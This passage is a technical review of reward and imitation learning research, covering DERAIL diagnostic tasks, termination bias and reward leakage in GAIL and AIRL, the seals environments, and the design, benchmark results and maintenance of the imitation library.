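BC came close to the expert on NoisyObs, LargestSum and ProcGoal, but did little better than random on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues conjecture that BC has more trouble with unfamiliar states, whereas reward learners have a built-in tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. ProcGoal also requires generalisation, but they suggest that its discrete states and actions made this easier. Compounding errors may have contributed to BC's poor result on Parabola, since the expert never leaves the curve.

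Implementations of the same algorithm also performed differently. On Parabola, the imitation library's AIRL came close to the expert, while Justin Fu's AIRL code did worse than random. On ProcGoal, Fu's version did better than the library's version with a state-action reward. For GAIL, the imitation library beat Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement learning library, on every task. Since nobody tuned the settings, these gaps could come from poor defaults as well as from bugs or design choices.

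The tasks do not isolate faults perfectly either. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm given the true reward still failed to match the expert on Sort in some runs, so a reward learner could score badly there even after learning the right reward.

### Why DRLHP can stop learning

DRLHP's scores varied widely between runs, and it did worse on Branching than the methods that learn from demonstrations. An agent acting at random has to get ten two-way choices right to reach the reward, which happens about once in a thousand episodes. A method with demonstrations can copy the path, but DRLHP has to find it by chance several times before it can learn much from the comparisons.

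Freire and colleagues suspected a more general weakness in DRLHP, which takes its questions from the behaviour of a policy trained on the reward model's current estimates. Suppose the policy reaches a very good state for the first time. The reward model's estimate for that state is arbitrary, and probably lower than its estimate for some familiar, decent state. Training then steers the policy away from the better state, so no further questions cover it and the estimate stays wrong.

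An odd result on NoisyObs fits this account. On a 7×7 grid, raising the number of random inputs from 5 to 50 increased DRLHP's average score and made its runs more consistent, although the extra inputs contain no useful information. Freire and colleagues think the noise kept the policy's behaviour varied, which gave the reward model a wider range of comparisons. With 500 random inputs, the average fell again because the true reward became too hard to pick out.

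They tried three remedies:

- Training the policy more slowly, so that it stays random for longer, brought only a modest gain on Branching.
- Making the policy take a random action 10% of the time while it collects behaviour for comparison gave large gains on Branching and LargestSum. Scores on the other tasks stayed about the same or rose, which made this the most dependable change.
- Paying the policy a bonus for situations that were rare in earlier questions also helped on Branching and LargestSum. But this version did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because those tasks have so many states that the agent explored too much.

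The experiment shows why small tasks are useful. On a large benchmark, the bonus's benefit and harm could have cancelled out in one average score. The experiment is weaker evidence about learning from people, because none of the ten tasks includes wrong answers to comparisons or clumsy demonstrations.

Freire and colleagues also hoped that, with wide coverage, success on DERAIL would suggest success on general tasks, but they did not check whether DERAIL scores predict scores on larger benchmarks. Failing a DERAIL test is more informative than passing it, as with unit tests.

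### EarlyTerm and termination bias

The two EarlyTerm tasks expose a fault that also affects the standard benchmarks. In each task, the agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or end the episode after two. Each step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode early.

Many implementations of imitation learning treat everything after the end of an episode as worth zero. The effect is easiest to calculate for a GAIL discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs $D=0.5$ for every state and action. Researchers commonly use one of two formulas to turn $D$ into a reward, and they give opposite results:

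| Reward formula | Each step | Staying ten steps | Leaving after two | The agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.69 | +6.9 | +1.4 | Stay |
| log D | −0.69 | −6.9 | −1.4 | Leave |

The formula determines what the agent does, regardless of what the expert did, and the results of the three GAIL implementations were consistent with this. The versions in the imitation library and Stable Baselines matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. Fu's version succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. Testing on either task alone would have made at least one implementation appear to work.

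DRLHP, by contrast, failed because the implementation compared pieces of behaviour of equal length, which all have the same total reward on these tasks. The comparisons therefore carried no information about the reward, so the reward model kept its random starting values and the results varied by chance from random to expert level.

EarlyTerm adapts an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), which also shows that a well-trained discriminator may not help. The expert goes from state A to state B and then to the goal. Another agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, a discriminator trained to tell these two apart gives almost nothing for the step back, 0.69 for each step from A to B and 1.10 for the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's route 1.78,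 so the agent does better by looping between A and B than by finishing.

The same thing happened on a less artificial problem. Kostrikov and colleagues had people in virtual reality headsets demonstrate how a simulated robot arm should reach a block as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward, the learner failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it is also biased early in training. The discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so most rewards are negative at first, and the agent often learns to end the episode to avoid them.

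Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by treating "the episode is over" as a state like any other. They added a flag to the observation to mark this state and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator learns to reward this state as expert-like, so the agent no longer loses out by stopping. With this change and a more efficient training method, the robot arm quickly learned the task.

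*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, still gives the one-sided formula −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward. It discusses a different problem with this reward, which rises sharply as $D$ approaches 1 and makes training unstable. A method called CREDO solves this by capping the reward, but the capped reward is still never negative, so the incentive to prolong episodes remains.

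### Why correcting the bias does not remove the leak

Termination bias is a fault in the learner, but the benchmarks have a separate fault. An environment's designer usually ends episodes at success or failure, which reveals part of the goal.

The imitation library's documentation makes this argument with two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward trains it to keep the pole up. In MountainCar, the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward trains it to get there quickly. A reward learner can therefore solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. Success on these tasks gives almost no evidence of how the learner would do on tasks where the end of an episode is less informative.

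Kostrikov and colleagues tested a constant reward on the Hopper, a simulated robot whose task rewards it for staying upright. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and trained the policy on the resulting reward, without any demonstrations. The policy reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat BC, which did have demonstrations. They report this result only for the Hopper, so one third is not a general figure for GAIL.

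Amanda Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, found a similar effect in mazes that the agent sees as images. She removed the part of the discriminator's training that uses the expert's data, which left a network that gave the same negative reward for everything. In her experiments, which used only three random seeds, the agent still learned to reach the exit quickly, while normal GAIL, trained on the demonstrations, failed.

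The leak mattered less in some of Dsouza's other experiments. When she added lava, which also ends the episode, the trick stopped working, because a negative reward makes lava as attractive as the exit. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that the usual GAIL rewards fail in tasks with several terminal states. Dsouza also tried several hand-picked constant rewards in her mazes without success, so a learner can't always use a leak.

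Kostrikov and colleagues' correction does not solve this problem. It lets every algorithm learn from the demonstrations whether ending an episode is good or bad, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But on CartPole a learner still needs to know nothing else, so episode endings still leak the reward.

The library's developers therefore recommend testing only on environments with a fixed horizon, where every episode lasts the same number of steps. Christiano and colleagues did this in their DRLHP experiments for the same reason. The imitation library raises an error when GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP is trained on a variable horizon, unless the user sets an option to allow it. BC and DAgger are exempt because they learn from individual steps and cannot exploit an episode's length.

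The rule usually makes training slower, because variable horizons cut off stretches where the outcome is already settled. The developers accept three exceptions. Researchers may want to study the bias itself, and programmers may need to check that the code still runs on variable-horizon environments. The third exception is a trivial ending combined with a complex goal, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. Knowing that it should stay upright helps the robot little with solving the cube. Even then, the developers want researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

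### The rebuilt environments in seals

The seals package contains versions of familiar benchmarks that follow this rule. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) calls them "renovated" environments. They remove side channels that reveal the reward, such as the end of an episode or a score on the screen, and they include everything the reward depends on in the observation. Without this second change, a reward model could fail simply because it lacked the information it needed.

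seals' *Utilities* describes two ways to fix an episode's length. One puts the agent in an artificial final state when the original episode would have ended. The agent's actions then have no effect, and by default it keeps receiving the last observation and a reward of zero. The other silently starts a new episode and hides the break. For simulated robots that would normally stop when they fall, Dsouza notes that seals turns off the early ending.

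She also argues that fixed horizons leave it unclear what the agent should do once it has reached the goal. In seals' artificial final state, every action is equally good, but the demonstrations still contain some action for each remaining step. A discriminator that takes actions as input could penalise the learner for choosing different actions from the demonstrator there, even though the choice has no effect on the task.

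The Atari games in seals are only partly fixed. They have constant-length episodes, but most of the games still show the score in the observation, according to the package's description, HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*. (CHAI publishes its code under the name HumanCompatibleAI.) A reward model could learn to read the score from the screen and ignore the play. A later update hides the score in seven games, according to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*.

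Development appears to have stopped. HumanCompatibleAI last merged a change into the main version on 18 September 2023, a small fix for Python 3.9. A few weeks earlier, the developers had moved the package to Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, dates the last activity to 19 September 2023, and as of June 2026 nobody had updated the repository since. The package's description still calls it an early beta under active development.

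New users may therefore need older versions of other software. seals' *Installation Instructions* still specify MuJoCo 1.5, the physics simulator behind the robot tasks. Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests* lists an open report that seals does not work with MuJoCo 3.1.1. Another open report concerns a variable horizon in seals' version of CartPole, so anyone using that environment should check the episode lengths first.

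## The imitation library: how it is built, how well it performs and who uses it

In DERAIL's tests, different implementations of the same algorithm got different results, and the imitation library exists largely to provide implementations good enough to use as baselines. When Gleave and colleagues described the library in 2022, most other packages had only one or two algorithms, and nobody had updated the code released with the GAIL and AIRL papers in more than four years.

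Version 1.0.0 added a beta version of soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) to the seven algorithms the library had in 2022 (BC, DAgger, GAIL, AIRL, maximum causal entropy IRL, DRLHP and the density baseline). SQIL replaces the discriminator with a fixed reward of 1 for every step in the demonstrations and 0 for every step by the learner. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that the learner's steps still earn 0 when it acts just like the expert, so its performance can collapse if training goes on too long.

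### One round of adversarial training

GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code in the library and differ only in the discriminator. A round of training works roughly like this:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and a buffer stores its steps.
2. The trainer draws a batch of steps from the demonstrations and another from the buffer.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the two batches apart. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times.
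4. The trainer turns the discriminator's output into a reward, which replaces the environment's own reward. The policy therefore never trains on the true reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm from Stable-Baselines3, a general PyTorch library, updates the policy to earn more of the new reward. The next round then begins.

For example, *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) used the same settings for both methods. Each round had eight discriminator updates with batches of 16 demonstration steps, and the buffer held 512 of the policy's steps.

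GAIL's network outputs $D$ directly, while AIRL's outputs $f$, from which the trainer calculates $D$. In their standard forms, the two methods then compute different rewards:

$$r_{\text{GAIL}}=-\log(1-D),\qquad r_{\text{AIRL}}=\log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a,s')-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The last equality holds because AIRL's definition of $D$ makes $D/(1-D)$ equal to $\exp f/\pi$. The $-\log\pi$ term rewards the policy for staying random.

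The two formulas give nearly the same reward for expert-like behaviour. At $D=0.9$, GAIL gives 2.30 and AIRL gives 2.20. At $D=0.1$, GAIL gives 0.11, but AIRL gives −2.20.

### Interchangeable parts

Every algorithm in the library has a `train` method, and those that learn from demonstrations all load the demonstrations in the same way. A researcher can therefore run several methods on one task with few changes to the code. The library's *Developer Guide* describes reward networks that can take the state, the action and the next state as input. These include ordinary networks, convolutional networks for images, and ensembles, which combine several networks.

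Users can choose any of seven reinforcement learning algorithms from Stable-Baselines3 or supply their own. OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines2 and the older GAIL and AIRL code each supported only one, TRPO. This flexibility matters for fair comparisons, because if two imitation methods use different reinforcement learning algorithms, that difference may explain most of the gap between their scores.

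The library also has a wrapper that makes a policy act partly at random. In the DERAIL experiments, adding this kind of randomness was the most dependable way to improve DRLHP.

Automated tests run 98% of the library's code, compared with about 89% for Stable Baselines2 and 49% for OpenAI Baselines. But an algorithm can pass these tests and still learn badly, so Gleave and colleagues also measured how well its algorithms perform.

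### Two benchmarks with different results

The 2022 benchmark covered GAIL, AIRL, BC and DAgger on five simulated robots from seals, with five random seeds for each combination. Most scores were close to the expert's, but there were three clear failures:

- AIRL scored −110 on Ant, a four-legged robot. The expert scored 2,408 and a random policy scored −356.
- AIRL scored 722 on Walker, where the expert scored 2,673.
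- DAgger scored 442 on Hopper, where the expert scored 2,631.

Gleave and colleagues suggested that the algorithms might do badly on these robots. The original AIRL paper did not test on Walker, and the original DAgger paper did not test on Hopper. The AIRL paper reported success on Ant, but with a custom version of the robot.

imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives later results from ten runs per combination. The table below shows the 2022 score followed by the later one, scaled as for DERAIL from 0 (random) to 1 (expert). The 2022 figures are conversions of the published raw scores.

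| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 1.01 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.96 |
| AIRL | 0.09 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.63 | 1.02 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.28 / 0.46 |
| BC | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| DAgger | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.19 / 1.02 | 0.19 / 1.01 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

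AIRL improved from near-random to near-expert on Ant, so its failure there in 2022 was not an inherent limit of the algorithm. But it got much worse on HalfCheetah, where it had previously matched the expert. Its later HalfCheetah runs varied widely, with a mean raw score of 938 and a standard deviation of 805.

In the later Hopper results, BC has a raw score of only 204 but a normalised score of 1.00. These figures are consistent because the expert was much weaker than before. AIRL's standard deviation is 93.3 in raw points and 0.373 on the normalised scale, so the gap between the random policy and the expert must be about 250 points. AIRL's mean of 184 corresponds to 0.92, which puts the expert at about 204.

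The same calculation for the other robots gives these approximate reference scores:

| Robot | Expert in 2022 | Later expert | Random policy in 2022 | Later random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 | 2,540 | −356 | −360 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,465 | 1,670 | −272 | −290 |
| Hopper | 2,631 | 204 | −60 | −47 |
| Swimmer | 298 | 295 | 1 | 3 |
| Walker | 2,673 | 2,500 | −22 | 0 |

The random policies scored about the same both times, so a change in how the environments calculate reward is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the later experts for HalfCheetah and Hopper were worse. DAgger's apparent recovery on Hopper is therefore misleading. Its normalised score rose from 0.19 to 1.01, but its raw score fell from 442 to 205.

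The environments also moved from version 0 to version 1, and imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) list newly tuned settings and a switch from Gym to Gymnasium. On Ant, the expert barely changed, so better settings or different software probably explain AIRL's improvement. On HalfCheetah, the weaker expert could also have contributed to AIRL's decline. Nobody has published a test that changes these factors one at a time.

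The later summary also has problems. On HalfCheetah, it converts GAIL's raw score of 1,595 to 0.96 but DAgger's 1,615 to 1.02, so DAgger's scores must use a different reference. It also gives GAIL an average of 0.957 over the middle half of its runs, which is outside the stated confidence interval of 0.965 to 0.970.

Anyone using these algorithms as baselines should therefore rerun them with the same environments, demonstrations and tuning effort as the new method, and report the expert's raw score. Neither benchmark includes DRLHP, so these figures don't measure how well the library learns from preferences.

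### An independent comparison

Arulkumaran and Lillrank wrote their own code for six imitation methods and tested them on four of the simulated robots. All six used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, and the same public expert data. For each method and amount of data, they made 30 attempts to find good settings, then did ten runs with the best ones. They also used BC as a baseline.

GAIL was the most reliable method. With five expert trajectories, it scored 5,439 on Ant and 11,239 on HalfCheetah, compared with 588 and 52 for BC. With 25 trajectories, BC reached 4,698 on Ant and came close to GAIL on Hopper and Walker, but scored only about half as much as GAIL on HalfCheetah.

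This is consistent with the library's benchmarks, where a well-tuned GAIL can also match experts on these robots. It does not settle how GAIL compares with AIRL, because Arulkumaran and Lillrank treated AIRL's reward formula and shaping term as optional settings for GAIL.

They also partly explain why BC performed poorly in the original GAIL paper. Ho and Ermon kept only some of the steps from each expert trajectory. Steps sampled from many trajectories cover more situations than the same number of steps from a few complete ones. BC does better with complete trajectories.

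Three of the six methods mostly failed after Arulkumaran and Lillrank adapted them to SAC, which reuses old experience. The original versions, which train only on fresh experience, had worked in an earlier version of the code. The learned reward still rose in the failed runs, as it would have in a successful run, so a rising learned reward is poor evidence that imitation is working.

### Learned rewards that cannot train a new policy

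DRLHP trains a policy and a reward model together, and researchers usually judge the result by the policy's behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used the library's DRLHP code to test the reward model itself. They froze it, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and scored that policy with the true reward.

The main experiment used the seals version of HalfCheetah, which adds the robot's horizontal position to the observation because the reward depends on forward speed. A program made 2,000 comparisons between two clips, choosing the better one with a probability that depended on the true rewards.

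McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues think this is because a policy that trains longer soon mostly behaves well, so the comparisons contain few examples of bad or mediocre behaviour. The reward model then gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out acting at random. The original policy had already passed through that stage with earlier versions of the reward.

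A second experiment shows a related failure in a two-room grid, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave it high rewards by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many scored close to zero. Averaging five reward models reduced these accidental rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original.

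These tasks are simple, and McKinney and colleagues say the same fixes may not work at larger scale. The HalfCheetah result also doesn't always hold, since longer training did not harm new policies in another small grid. Still, the experiments show that a policy can behave well even when the reward learned alongside it is unreliable. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward cannot train a new policy is really a way of learning policies, and they want researchers to use retraining as a test more often.

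Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues applied this kind of test to AIRL (*Hybrid-AIRL*, 2026). They learned rewards from records of online poker games, then trained new agents on those rewards. The agent trained on AIRL's reward lost to a standard agent trained on the game's payouts by 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable. The agent trained on the reward from the researchers' own method, which adds a direct penalty for departing from the expert's actions, beat the standard agent by 96 thousandths per hand.

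In a further experiment on MountainCar, Silue and colleagues varied the weight of that penalty. The weight that gave the best original policy did not always give the best reward for training a new agent, which fits the HalfCheetah results.

### Who uses the library

The library has most clearly influenced Stable-Baselines3, whose developers dropped their own imitation algorithms in favour of it. Stable-Baselines3's *Imitation Learning* guide refers users to the library for BC, DAgger, GAIL and AIRL.

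Elhadad and colleagues used version 1.0.1 of imitation for BC, GAIL and AIRL in GRAIL, a method that infers an agent's goal from its early actions. GRAIL trains one policy for each possible goal, then picks the goal whose policy best predicts the observed actions. This helps when people have habits. For example, someone who always walks to the shop through a park is probably not going to the shop if they set off in another direction, even when that route is just as short.

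In a grid task with two goals and habits of this kind, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from 20–40% of the path. An older method that assumed no such habits had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5, where F1 combines missed and false identifications and 1 is perfect. With six goals and inefficient movements, the three versions scored 0.84 (BC), 0.79 (GAIL) and 0.77 (AIRL) from 30% of the path, and the older method scored 0.57. The older method was usually slightly better when the agent moved efficiently and there were two goals.

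Elhadad and colleagues gave all their demonstrations the same length because GAIL and AIRL required it. The library's rule against variable horizons therefore affected the design of a study that was not about reward leaks. GRAIL uses only AIRL's policy, so its results are not evidence about the quality of AIRL's learned rewards.

Recent use for preference learning is harder to confirm. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) introduces software that simulates six types of human feedback and works with imitation, but this does not show that its experiments used the library's algorithms. Other projects use different code. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of preference learning for robots, cites the code of B-Pref, a benchmark for learning from preferences.

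### Maintenance

Version 1.0.0, the first stable release, came out on 31 October 2023. Version 1.0.1 added a fix for computers with more than one processing device and updated the documentation. *Recent Releases of imitation*, on ecosyste.ms, still listed 1.0.1 as the newest version around mid-2026.

The last recorded change to the code was made on 7 January 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *Imitation Learning Baseline Implementations*. That record ends in March 2025, when the project had 1,443 GitHub stars and 91 open issues. GRAIL shows that the library is still usable, but new users may have to wait for fixes.

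### What the library leaves out

The library uses separate algorithms for demonstrations and comparisons. A researcher can run one after the other, but two studies from 2025 suggest that this works poorly. *Residual Reward Models* reports that when a reward model first trained on demonstrations was switched to training on preferences, its updates immediately shrank to nearly zero.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) instead trains one reward model on both demonstrations and preferences throughout. With simulated feedback on HalfCheetah, this method scored 5,650, while training first on demonstrations and then on preferences scored at most 1,540.

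The library's largest omission is preference training for language models. Brown and colleagues describe the usual process, in which a model learns first from demonstrations by behavioural cloning and then from human preferences. The second stage often uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, much as DRLHP does. The library supports both kinds of learning, but its built-in networks and training algorithms are for agents in simulated environments, not for large pretrained language models.

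Reward models are now often large pretrained models. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) built reward models from Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, which process both images and text, to score the steps of agents that operate websites and phones. The scores supplied preference data for training the agents with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the imitation library does not implement. DPO trains a model directly on preferences, so it produces no separate reward model to freeze and reuse in the kind of retraining test that McKinney and colleagues recommend.
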